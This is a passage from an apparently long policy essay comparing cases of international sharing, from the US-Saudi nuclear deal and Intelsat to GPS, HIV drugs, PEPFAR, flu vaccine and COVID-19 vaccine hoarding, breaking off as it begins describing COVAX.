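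Under the new terms, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes sense. If they then agree in writing, a plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5%, and to 20% after a further study. Reaching 20% takes most of the enrichment work needed to make bomb material. The Arms Control Association says the United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

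IAEA inspectors would get extra access, but only at sites covered by the agreement, so they might have no right to visit a suspected secret site elsewhere. This matters because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same "as soon as possible". There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has a weapons programme.

Supporters say that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will supply the technology with weaker controls. The Arms Control Association doubts this, since both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and neither has yet supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Russia also makes money by selling fuel for the reactors it builds. But suppliers do compete to sell the reactors themselves. Saudi Arabia has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, and the US agreement is meant to favour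 American suppliers. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) supports approving the deal, with measures to limit the risk of proliferation.

The terms also differ from those the United States gave a neighbour, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing. American officials came to call this commitment the "gold standard". The UAE's agreement allows it to ask for new terms if another country in the Middle East gets better ones.

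According to ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026), the administration sent the Saudi agreement to Congress in August but said cooperation would still depend on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The agreement itself contains no such condition. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would take effect later that month and run for 30 years. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

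### Seventy years of sharing on the six measures

| Measure | Civilian nuclear technology since the 1950s |
|---|---|
| How much | More than 2,000 cooperation agreements by 2000; 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes by 2017; very little enrichment or reprocessing technology |
| To whom | Mainly allies, fellow democracies and enemies of the supplier's enemies; few of the poorest countries got power stations |
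| On what terms | At first a promise of peaceful use, later inspection of all nuclear facilities, with an exemption for India |
| How soon | Research reactors from the 1950s; no American enrichment technology so far for countries without nuclear weapons |
| At what cost to the giver | Some aid, but mostly commercial sales; a contribution to at least one new nuclear arsenal |
| For how long | Seventy years overall, with interruptions and new conditions for individual countries |

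Nuclear sharing has lasted far longer than the Marshall Plan, largely because suppliers could make money from it. But a long programme did not guarantee a steady supply to any one country. The United States had promised India 30 years of fuel for its Tarapur power plant, but handed the supply over to France after 19. India kept its reactors running because it could turn to other suppliers, and the Soviet Union helped after 1974 because it wanted to keep India on its side.

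Rivalry between suppliers has also affected the terms. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992, soon after the Cold War ended, though the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 was also a reason. The United States relaxed its terms for India when it wanted a partner against China, and for Saudi Arabia when it wanted business and diplomatic help in the Middle East. The UAE, which had accepted the strictest terms, got no comparable offer of enrichment technology.

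## Satellites, GPS, HIV drugs and flu vaccine: four cases from 1964 to 2009

Famous cases make a poor sample, so four less famous ones offer a useful check. In the satellite case, the United States gradually gave up control of an organisation it had founded. In the HIV case, it spent two decades treating people in poor countries, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, which relay telephone calls and television between continents. AT&T, which carried almost all American international calls, wanted to build its own network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the government objected because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and hoped to win poorer countries over from the Soviet Union. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve those countries,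 since most calls were between the United States and Europe. The satellites it was developing also moved across the sky, so they needed expensive ground stations.

In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company under government supervision, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly. Each member paid a share of the costs and got the same share of the ownership and the votes. Forecasts of telephone traffic determined the shares, which favoured the United States as the largest user.

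The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives Comsat 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat also managed the system. The rules gave its partners some influence:

- On 14 kinds of important decision, Comsat needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree.
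- If members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as a launch or a large contract, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Comsat could then go ahead without Europe.
- Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% of the votes in total. Comsat's share would therefore stay above 50%, and the others could never outvote it.

Any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies, could apply to join. But the United States had kept developing countries out of the founding negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country.

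Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited region by 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing. By 1996 it had 139 member countries, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), an audit for the US Senate. Intelsat charged the same rates for a given service worldwide, so when competition later forced prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor countries too.

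The United States was much less willing to help anyone build a competing system. Intelsat's members could use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system, and the rule excluded rockets. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)*, Rostow (1967) sent government departments a White House policy that allowed them to refuse satellite technology and launches to countries that might undermine the single global system. The policy exempted ground stations, which other countries needed to become customers.

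This policy affected France and West Germany when they built two communications satellites called Symphonie. They had no working European rocket, so they turned to NASA, the American space agency. Badenoch recounts in *The unfinished Symphonie* that NASA launched them in 1974 and 1975 on condition that nobody used them commercially. By then European governments had decided to develop their own rocket, Ariane, partly because they could not rely on American launches. Ariane later took most of the world's commercial launch market.

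American control of Intelsat declined in stages. European governments had accepted the 1964 terms on the promise of a new agreement later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from Comsat after a transition, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Comsat's share kept falling as other countries used the satellites more, and was 19% by 1996.

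President Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat from 1984, and its members privatised it in 2001. Forethought attributes the privatisation to commercial competition and to the end of the Cold War, which had given the United States a political reason to support the system.

The United States could have built the first satellites alone, and no foreign government had forced it to share. But it needed other countries to run a global system, because they had to allow ground stations on their territory and had votes on which radio frequencies satellites could use. Sharing ownership was also cheap. The founders expected to spend $200 million on the system. Comsat's share was $122 million, on which it earned a return. In the early 1970s, American investors supplied about half of Intelsat's capital, while American suppliers received more than 90% of its spending.

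### GPS

The US Department of Defense developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own forces. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan responded by promising that civilian aircraft everywhere could use GPS for free once it was ready. The full system began operating in 1995.

GPS is unusually easy to share because of how it works:

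1. Each satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the exact time.
2. A receiver notes when the signal arrives. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a signal that took 0.07 seconds came from about 21,000 kilometres away.
3. The receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to work out its position. Three distances would be enough if its own clock were perfect, and the fourth corrects the clock.

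A GPS receiver calculates its own position from the satellites' signals and sends nothing back, so a billion people can use the same signals without weakening them or requiring another satellite. By contrast, an Intelsat telephone call took up capacity that nobody else could use at the same time. The United States needed GPS satellites for its military anyway, so an extra civilian user cost it nothing.

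The United States worried that enemies would use the signal, so it added errors to the civilian version, a practice called Selective Availability. A clock error of only a third of a millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by 100 metres. The American military had a separate, more accurate signal.

President Bill Clinton stopped the degrading of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, six years before a deadline he had set in 1996. Civilian positions immediately became up to ten times more accurate. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the Secretary of Defense had recommended the change and that it would have minimal impact on national security. The military had shown it could block GPS in a particular region instead. The deliberate errors had also become less useful, because the US Coast Guard and others were already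 broadcasting corrections for them.

Openness also helped American business. The White House counted more than 4 million GPS users in 2000 and expected the market for GPS applications to double to over $16 billion within three years. In 2007, according to its page *Selective Availability*, the government decided to buy future satellites without the equipment for degrading the signal, which made the policy of openness very hard to reverse.

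Other powers still spent billions on their own systems, mainly because they wanted control. Russia completed GLONASS, which the Soviet Union had started, the European Union built Galileo, and China finished BeiDou in 2020. *BeiDou* traces China's decision to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when an unexpected GPS disruption reportedly made the Chinese army lose track of missiles it had fired. President Vladimir Putin complained that Russians had no choice but to rely on American satellites, according to *More Nations Crave Independent Satellite Navigation Systems*. European planners also wanted to depend less on GPS, DW reports.

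These governments had reason to worry, since Clinton had mentioned in his statement the ability to deny GPS to a region. Free access met the needs of drivers and farmers, but military planners had to consider what would happen if the United States withdrew it. The duplication was expensive, but it has made navigation more reliable for civilians because most devices can now use signals from several systems.

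### American pressure against cheap HIV drugs

By 1996 a combination of antiretroviral drugs could keep people with HIV alive for many years. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in rich countries, while most people with HIV lived in African countries where almost nobody could pay that. The pills were cheap to make, but patents kept the price high by preventing other companies from selling copies, known as generics.

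In 1997 South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper, partly by allowing imports of patented drugs from countries where they cost less. About 40 drug companies challenged it in court. The US government supported the industry, arguing that the law threatened patent rights. It put South Africa on a trade watch list and withheld some tariff reductions to press for changes to the law.

The policy became embarrassing in June 1999, when AIDS activists began disrupting Vice President Al Gore's campaign events. The United States dropped its pressure on South Africa that September. In May 2000 Clinton ordered officials not to oppose African countries' measures to obtain HIV drugs, as long as those measures complied with world trade rules.

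Competition then brought down the price. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination to the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. The companies withdrew their South African lawsuit in April. In November the members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States, affirmed that governments could override patents to protect public health.

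For several years the United States, the leading power in medicine, actively slowed the spread of lifesaving HIV drugs. Sharing them would have cost taxpayers little, but drug companies feared that cheap copies would weaken patents and lower prices in their main markets. The US government changed its policy only after campaigners made it politically damaging.

### PEPFAR, 2003 to 2025

In his State of the Union address in January 2003, President George W. Bush said that nearly 30 million Africans had HIV and only about 50,000 of them were getting the drugs they needed. He asked Congress for $15 billion over five years for the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists both supported the plan, and the House of Representatives passed it by 375 votes to 41.

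Cheap generics made the plan realistic. Bush noted that the price of treatment had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300. That meant $1 billion could buy a year's drugs for more than 3 million people instead of about 83,000. PEPFAR mostly bought brand-name drugs at first, because it required drugs to be approved by American or other strict regulators. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration created a faster route for approving generics. Charles Holmes and colleagues (2010) found that generics rose from 15% of the drug packs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008.

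The programme at first focused on 15 countries, 12 of them in Africa. Congress attached conditions that reflected American politics more than medical evidence. One-third of the prevention money had to promote sexual abstinence until marriage, a rule Congress relaxed in 2008, and organisations receiving funds had to oppose prostitution.

By 2023 the United States had spent more than $110 billion fighting HIV worldwide through PEPFAR, including its contributions to the Global Fund, which also pays for HIV treatment. Recent spending of nearly $7 billion a year was about 0.025% of US GDP. The Marshall Plan's average share of GDP was around fifty times larger, but PEPFAR lasted much longer. In 2024 PEPFAR supported treatment for more than 20 million people.

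The State Department credits PEPFAR with saving more than 25 million lives. Such figures come from models. Researchers estimate how many people in each country have HIV and how many would die each year without treatment, then compare those deaths with the number expected given the treatment people received. The effect of the drugs is well established, but it is harder to estimate how many patients would have received them without PEPFAR, since the Global Fund and African governments also paid for treatment.

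Comparisons between countries give independent evidence of PEPFAR's effect. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012), by Eran Bendavid and colleagues, used surveys covering 1.5 million adults in 27 African countries to compare nine countries where PEPFAR concentrated its work with 18 others, before and after the program began. Adults' odds of dying in the PEPFAR countries were about 16% lower than the trend elsewhere would have suggested, or about 740,000 deaths avoided from 2004 to 2008. In Tanzania and Rwanda, death rates were also lower in the districts where PEPFAR was more active.

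That estimate covers only nine countries and the first five years, when far fewer people were on treatment, so it does not contradict the official figure. It makes it very likely that PEPFAR saved millions of lives over two decades, though the exact number depends on the model.

Political support had begun to weaken before the cuts of 2025. In 2023 a dispute over abortion blocked the usual five-year renewal, and Congress later extended the programme by only one year. In January 2025 President Donald Trump paused almost all foreign aid, and clinics that depended on PEPFAR closed or sent staff home. The administration soon exempted lifesaving treatment from the pause, but not most prevention. It also dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had delivered much of the programme.

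The cuts hurt HIV prevention most. UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV, reported in November 2025 that the number of people taking drugs to avoid infection had fallen by 64% in Burundi and 38% in Uganda. It had earlier projected 4 million extra deaths and 6 million extra infections by 2029 if American HIV funding ended completely and nobody replaced it. The funding has not ended completely. Congress rejected a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR in July 2025, and in September the administration said it would keep paying for drugs and frontline health workers for the next fiscal year while moving costs to recipient governments. The number of deaths so far is hard to establish, partly because the cuts also disrupted data collection.

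### Flu vaccine in 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States in the spring of 2009, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Factories could not make enough vaccine for everyone before the next wave. Rich countries already had contracts that guaranteed them doses in a pandemic, or quickly signed new ones. According to David Fidler's *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (2010), they bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could produce. They did much the same with COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.

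Governments and manufacturers promised to share the vaccine before most of it was available. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline together offered the WHO 150 million doses. On 17 September the United States and eight other countries said they would donate vaccine, with the United States offering 10% of its supply.

Production then fell behind schedule. By mid-October the United States had received far less vaccine than officials had hoped, and people queued for hours to get it. In late October the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said the country would have to vaccinate Americans at high risk before donating doses. Australia, a US ally, told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet Australian needs before exporting doses to the United States.

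Vaccination began in the United States in early October 2009, and the autumn wave peaked there later that month. The WHO's first deliveries reached recipient countries in January 2010. The WHO eventually supplied 78 million doses to 77 countries, well under half of the roughly 200 million that governments and companies had pledged. Some of the delay came from negotiations over legal liability and from recipients' own preparations.

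By the time donations arrived, rich countries had a surplus. Adults turned out to need one dose instead of two, the illness was milder than governments had feared, and many people did not want the vaccine. France had ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than 6 million people and cancelled orders for 50 million. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimate that the pandemic killed about 284,500 people in its first year, just over half of them in Africa and Southeast Asia. Nobody knows how many of them earlier and fairer distribution would have saved, because much of the world's first wave came before any vaccine existed.

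### What separates the generous cases

| Case | Cost of one more user | Scarcity | Rivalry | Support at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Users paid for the capacity they used | Limited, and falling as satellites improved | Strong at first, with the Soviet Union | Strong until American companies wanted to compete |
| GPS | Nothing | None | Cold War at first, later competing systems | Military caution, then support from the military and business |
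| HIV drugs before 2000 | A small manufacturing cost, but a feared loss of profits | Created by patents | Little | Drug companies opposed sharing; activists supported it |
| PEPFAR | Under $300 a year for drugs, plus care | Little, once generics were available | Little | Strong in both parties, then weaker |
| Flu vaccine | A dose that a citizen might need | Severe until early 2010 | Little | Strong pressure to vaccinate citizens first |

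Scarcity best explains the flu case. The same governments that held back doses in October had plenty to give away a few months later, though neither their values nor their foreign rivals had changed much. GPS is at the opposite extreme, because Americans lost nothing when foreigners used it.

A low cost per user did not guarantee sharing. The cost to groups with political influence mattered as well as the cost to the treasury. HIV drugs were cheap to copy in the late 1990s, but the United States resisted copying because an influential industry expected to lose from it. American companies, by contrast, expected to gain from wider use of GPS.

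PEPFAR is the best evidence against the idea that leading powers share only to compete with a rival. Some American officials saw AIDS as a threat to stability in Africa, but the programme was not a response to a rival like the Soviet Union. GPS also became more open after the Cold War. Rivalry does help explain why the United States included poorer countries in Intelsat, and why its political interest in the organisation later faded.

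PEPFAR had no rival to counter, so it depended heavily on support at home. That support kept it going under presidents of both parties for more than twenty years, far longer than the Marshall Plan lasted. But people with HIV need drugs for life, and in January 2025 a new administration interrupted their supply within days of taking office.

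## The race for COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 and 2021

When COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, rich countries signed contracts for vaccines ahead of everyone else, as they had in the 2009 flu pandemic. This time they signed before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and they also paid for much of the development.

### Paying for vaccines before they existed

An advance purchase agreement is a contract to buy doses before regulators have approved the vaccine or factories have made it. Without one, a company that builds a factory early could lose its investment if the vaccine fails or the outbreak fades. Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022) explain in *“No Regrets” Purchasing in a pandemic* that these contracts transfer the risk to the buyer, who secures a supply in return. By August 2020 some high-income countries had already signed for about five doses per person.

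The United States went further with Operation Warp Speed, which its defence and health departments ran together. Companies normally wait for the results of a final trial, which takes months and tens of thousands of volunteers, before they invest in large-scale production. Warp Speed paid them to start production during the trial and accepted that some of the money would be wasted. *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) puts the American contracts for six vaccine candidates in 2020 at $18 billion.

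Moderna, which had never sold a product, developed its vaccine with US government scientists. In August 2020 it got a $1.5 billion contract for 100 million doses. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if regulators authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021. They authorised it six weeks before that deadline. Pfizer took less public money in the United States. It agreed to supply 100 million doses at $19.50 each, and the government would pay only after authorisation, as the doses arrived. Its German partner, BioNTech, had support from the German government and the European Union (EU).

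The programme worked very well for Americans. By the end of April 2021 the United States had more than 250 million doses for its own population.

### American orders at the front of the queue

The US government also used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to give most of its vaccine contracts priority. Companies with priority contracts had to pass the priority on to their suppliers, who had to fill those orders before ordinary ones. One American official compared this to "head-of-the-line" privileges, according to the military news service DVIDS. The priority system forced Catalent, a company that bottles medicines, to break a contract for making a thyroid eye disease drug.

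Foreign vaccine makers bought many of the same supplies. In May 2021, customers of ABEC, which makes the disposable bags that line vaccine tanks, said they were waiting 10 to 12 months for the bags. The head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's largest vaccine maker, accused the United States of imposing an "export embargo" on ingredients.

Bown says there was no embargo and that the sudden jump in demand would have caused shortages anyway. But the law may have made them worse. Suppliers could not charge more for priority orders, so they had less reason to expand. American officials also knew little about what factories in India and Europe needed, so they could not ration supplies well for the whole world. In June 2021 the United States removed the priority from three vaccines its regulator had not authorised.

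### Eleven doses for every Canadian

By 19 January 2021, Canada had agreements with seven companies for up to 414 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report 9—COVID-19 Vaccines*. That was almost 11 doses for each of its about 38 million people, when most of the vaccines needed only two.

Suppose each of the seven vaccines had a 50% chance of success, independent of the others. A country that ordered only one would have had a 50% chance of getting nothing, compared with 1 in 128, or less than 1%, for a country that ordered all seven. On average, three or four would succeed, so a country that ordered enough of each for everyone should expect a large surplus. Paying for that surplus insures the country against having no vaccine, and it costs little compared with months of lockdown.

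In fact regulators authorised six of the seven. By May 2022 Canada had paid for about 169 million doses and used about half. It had declared 50.6 million surplus but donated only 15.3 million of those, and another 13.6 million had expired before anyone accepted them. The auditor general criticised the waste but called the original contracts "a prudent approach", according to CP24's *Most unused COVID-19 vaccines will expire at the end of the year*.

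When many countries buy this insurance at once, they can claim more doses than the world can make. High-income countries have about 1.2 billion people. If all of them had ordered two doses per person of each of the seven vaccines, and six had worked, they would have had first claim on 14.4 billion doses. The world made 11.2 billion in 2021. Most rich countries ordered less than Canada, and companies did not fill every rich country's order before serving anyone else, but the orders still put rich countries ahead of others for a limited supply. Thornton and colleagues conclude that the contracts delayed vaccines for low- and middle-income countries.

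Countries could have had the same protection with far fewer doses by buying together, because they all faced the same risk that some vaccines would fail. If only two had worked, every country could have shared those two. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines jointly, was based on this idea, but rich countries mostly kept their own contracts as well.

Governments should not have spent less, because early funding got factories built sooner, which eventually helped everyone. Bown cites a model in which the United States should have spent more than three times as much as it did, spread across 27 vaccines. Other countries were harmed because governments claimed the first doses, and a government could have paid for the factories without claiming everything they made.

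### Who kept their doses?

The United States was the most obvious hoarder of vaccines in early 2021. Comparing it with the other producers helps show whether hoarding was particular to the United States, common to democracies or more general. The figures below come from several sources that count doses slightly differently.

| Producer | Doses made in 2021 | Share exported by spring | Total sent abroad | Given away |
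|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1 billion | 1% | More than 500 million | About 400 million by late January 2022 |
| European Union | More than 2.5 billion | 28% | 1.44 billion by the end of November | More than 255 million |
| United Kingdom | Unclear, but far fewer than the EU | Little or nothing | Unclear | About 30 million |
| India | 1.6 billion | 35% | 66 million by mid-April, then very few until late in the year | About 11 million by mid-April |
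| China | More than 4 billion | 42% | About 1.3 billion by the end of October | Under 60 million |
| Russia | 99 million of its Sputnik V vaccine by July | Under half by July | About 48 million by the summer | Very few |

**United States.** The government's contracts gave it all the first doses that American factories made, so it didn't need a formal export ban and never imposed one. Statista's *Vaccine doses produced and exported* puts American exports by spring 2021 at 3 million doses. The country even kept its doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, which other countries were already using but its own regulator had not authorised. It offered 60 million of those doses to other countries, but a safety review delayed them.

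American policy changed once supply caught up with demand at home. By 1 May every adult was eligible for vaccination, and in July the government ordered 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX at $7 each. More than half of the year's American output eventually went abroad. Bown thinks the United States also lost some of its industry because of the earlier restrictions. Companies could not be sure when American factories would be free to export, which gave them a reason to expand in Europe instead. The EU overtook the United States in total production in May, and India did so in June.

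**United Kingdom.** Britain used a contract in much the same way. AstraZeneca had promised it the first doses from British factories, which made exports to the EU almost impossible, DW reports. According to DW's *EU-UK relations hit new low over 'vaccine ban' comments*, the British government angrily denied having an export ban, but its officials could not immediately say whether any doses had left the country. Meanwhile, the EU sent Britain 131 million doses by the end of November.

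**European Union.** The EU let companies export vaccine even though, in March 2021, it had enough for only 10% to 12% of its own people. It had started requiring companies to get permission for exports in January, after AstraZeneca said it would miss its delivery schedule. In March, Italy used the new rules to stop about 250,000 AstraZeneca doses from going to Australia. This caused an outcry, but it was the only refusal among more than 2,700 requests by mid-October, according to *EU continues to play leading role in delivering vaccines to the world* (EEAS, 2021), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service.

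Most of these exports were sales, and rich customers did best. The European Commission's *Team Europe COVID-19 global solidarity* (2021) lists Japan as the largest customer, with 231 million doses. Africa got 165 million, or 11% of the total, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people. Donations came late. By 6 December EU countries had set aside 353 million doses to donate but had delivered only 118 million. The total delivered then more than doubled by the end of the month, according to figures in the Commission's *Statement by President von der Leyen on vaccine sharing in 2021*.

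India was generous at first, exporting more than 66 million doses by mid-April, before a devastating second wave led it to cut exports sharply, according to Launch and Scale Speedometer's *Taking a closer look at vaccine exports*. India eased the restrictions late in the year. Many poorer countries had been counting on Indian vaccines, so the cuts hurt them badly. But India had 1.4 billion people, most of them unvaccinated, and was much poorer than the countries that had bought several times what they needed.

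China supplied more vaccine to low- and middle-income countries in 2021 than COVAX did. It sold about 95% of that vaccine, according to Health Policy Watch's *China, not COVAX, Led Vaccine Exports to the World’s Middle Income Countries*. Upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil bought 59% of the doses, while only 2.6% went directly to low-income countries. Nine of the ten countries that received the most free doses belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Exporting vaccine was less of a sacrifice for China than for other countries because strict controls had kept its infections very low.

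Russia promised far more vaccine than it could make. It had agreements with 62 countries for about 1 billion doses but had exported only 48 million, Egypt Independent reports. One problem was that the second dose of Sputnik V differed from the first and was harder to produce. When infections rose in Russia in the summer of 2021, the Kremlin said domestic demand came first, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021).

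Hoarding was therefore not unique to the United States or to democracies. India and Russia, which have very different governments, both put their own people first when infections rose. The two big early exporters, China and the EU, also have very different governments. China could export because it had little COVID-19. The EU's exports are harder to explain, because it was in the middle of a severe wave. It exported partly because companies had chosen European factories to supply customers around the world, and the EU had not claimed all of their first doses. It could have seized doses later but mostly chose not to.

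None of the six producers gave away large numbers of doses while many of its own people were waiting for a first one, though six cases are too few to prove a rule. The EU accepted a real delay for its citizens, but mostly so that companies could honour contracts with other rich countries.

### The gap in vaccination

In early July 2021, roughly half of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about 1% in low-income countries. *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that in September 2021 at least 72% of people were fully vaccinated in each of the ten most vaccinated countries, compared with under 2% in the ten least vaccinated.

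*One year of exporting COVID-19 vaccines*, by Anabel González, reports that by February 2022 11.4% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose, and that the share in high-income countries was almost seven times as high. In October 2022 about 80% of people in low-income countries were still waiting for a first dose. Over the previous year, rich countries had administered almost 100 doses per 100 people, many of them boosters, while low-income countries had administered 27 per 100.

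Hoarding explains the gap best in the first half of 2021, when there wasn't enough vaccine for everyone. By 2022 there was plenty, and many poor countries were struggling more with refrigeration, staff shortages and people's reluctance to get vaccinated than with supply.

### Patents and know-how

Rich countries could also have shared the ability to make vaccines. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) suspend patents and some other protections, including those for trade secrets, on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. More than 100 countries came to support the proposal.

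The United States at first opposed the proposed waiver, but on 5 May 2021 the Biden administration said it would support one for vaccines. This was a striking change for a government that had once put pressure on South Africa over HIV drugs. But the WTO works by consensus, and the EU, Britain and Switzerland still objected. European leaders complained that the United States was offering other countries patents while keeping its doses. The offer cost the US government very little because any losses would fall on companies.

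Members finally agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when the world already had more vaccine than it could use. For five years, developing countries could let local manufacturers make patented COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent, and could export them more freely than WTO rules normally allow. The decision did not cover treatments or tests, or require companies to explain how to make their vaccines.

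Vaccine makers argued throughout that patents were not the problem. *Getting the world vaccinated against COVID-19* (2022), from the European drug industry's association, EFPIA, says that vaccine production is very complex and that patents helped companies work together and share technology. It counts 357 partnerships, 89% of which included technology transfer. It also denies that production was a bottleneck, since by January 2022 companies had made 12.1 billion doses and countries had used only 9.2 billion. *11 billion COVID-19 vaccines produced in 2021* (2021), from the industry groups IFPMA, DCVMN and BIO, credits voluntary collaboration for much of that year's output.

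The industry had an interest in saying this, but other evidence supports part of its case. In March 2021 Merck agreed to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine at a factory in North Carolina. Merck had long experience and help from both Johnson & Johnson and the US government, yet the factory produced nothing that year. Moderna had also promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but no other company produced a copy of its vaccine in 2021. A waiver in spring 2021 would probably have added few doses before 2022.

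But capacity depended partly on how much know-how the vaccine makers chose to share. A patent describes an invention, while know-how includes the practical details of running the process, such as how to get the same result in every batch. Indian companies had copied HIV pills without the inventors' help, but vaccines are much harder to copy.

AstraZeneca, which had licensed its vaccine from the University of Oxford, shared its know-how more widely than Pfizer or Moderna did. Its network grew to about 20 factories around the world. The Serum Institute alone made about 1.4 billion doses in 2021, 40% more than all American factories combined. China's vaccine companies signed 17 manufacturing agreements with 15 countries. These transfers increased production more than the WTO's decision did, but they also gave host governments control over the doses. When India stopped exports, countries relying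 on the Serum Institute had to wait.

### The mRNA centre in South Africa

Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In June 2021 the WHO announced a centre in South Africa that would learn to make mRNA vaccines and teach manufacturers in other poorer countries. The original makers declined to help, so scientists at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, worked from published information about Moderna's vaccine. By February 2022 they had made a small laboratory batch.

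This quick result showed that the makers could not keep the technology to themselves for ever. The WHO then chose Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tunisia as the first African countries to receive the technology. But much work remained to turn a laboratory batch into a vaccine that regulators would approve and a factory could make by the million. The centre came too late to help with the shortage of 2021, and as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, it turned to other diseases, including tuberculosis.

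Help from Moderna or Pfizer would have saved the centre months of work, but it might not have changed much in 2021, given how long Merck took. The strongest argument was for sharing know-how in 2020, alongside the first contracts, when the governments paying the companies had the most influence over them.

### Would voters have accepted sharing sooner?

Surveys suggest that voters would have accepted more vaccine donations than politicians made, though politicians who kept doses at home may have feared that voters would punish them for giving any away. Clarke, Roope and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on global rollout of COVID-19 vaccines*, questioned 8,209 adults in Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States in late 2020. In each country, between 48% and 56% were willing to donate some of their country's doses to poor countries, only 15% to 26% were not,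 and most of the rest didn't know.

The survey did not ask when the donations should happen, so people could have agreed while assuming that their own families would be vaccinated first. A British poll did ask about timing, and two-thirds of people said it was important to start sharing immediately. But according to the ONE Campaign's *UK backs sharing COVID-19 vaccines now to prevent new strains from emerging*, the poll was the work of groups that were campaigning for immediate sharing.

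A better test is *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* (Steinert, Sternberg and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 6,030 people in six EU countries who wanted a vaccine but had not yet had one. Between April and June 2021, respondents repeatedly chose whether a person in their own country or one in a low-income country should get a dose first. The two people also differed in age, job and risk of dying from COVID-19.

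Respondents gave the most weight to risk; 83% chose a foreigner at much higher risk over a fellow citizen of the same age, and 57% chose a fellow citizen at much higher risk even though the foreigner was an essential worker. With everything else equal, people in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden tended to favour the person in the poorer country, while Germans favoured their fellow citizen. The German survey took place at the height of a wave and the others when infections were low, which may account for some of the difference.

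These choices were still hypothetical, so respondents gave up no doses by being generous. Other German research that Steinert and colleagues review found more support for international vaccine agreements when the agreements cost households less and left more Germans vaccinated. In China, where few people were in immediate danger, *Attitudes Toward the Global Allocation of Chinese COVID-19 Vaccines* found strong support for sending vaccine abroad even before the country had reached herd immunity.

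A modest donation would have delayed a country's own vaccinations only briefly. If a country received enough vaccine for all its adults over 150 days, at a steady rate, and gave away a tenth of every delivery, vaccinating them all would take about 167 days. The last person would wait 17 days longer and the average person about eight. In the seven countries that Clarke and colleagues surveyed, between 37% and 43% of people supported giving away at least a tenth, far more than opposed any donation. During a severe wave, though, even a short delay could cause deaths at home, which a government would have had to defend to voters.

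## COVAX, 2020 to 2023: the attempt to share doses

In April 2020, before anyone knew whether a COVID-19 vaccine would work, a group of international organisations launched COVAX to buy vaccines jointly and divide them fairly among countries. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2009 flu pandemic, when poorer countries waited for rich countries' leftovers. COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses, most of them to poorer countries, but few arrived in the first half of 2021, when vaccines were scarcest.

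### How the scheme worked

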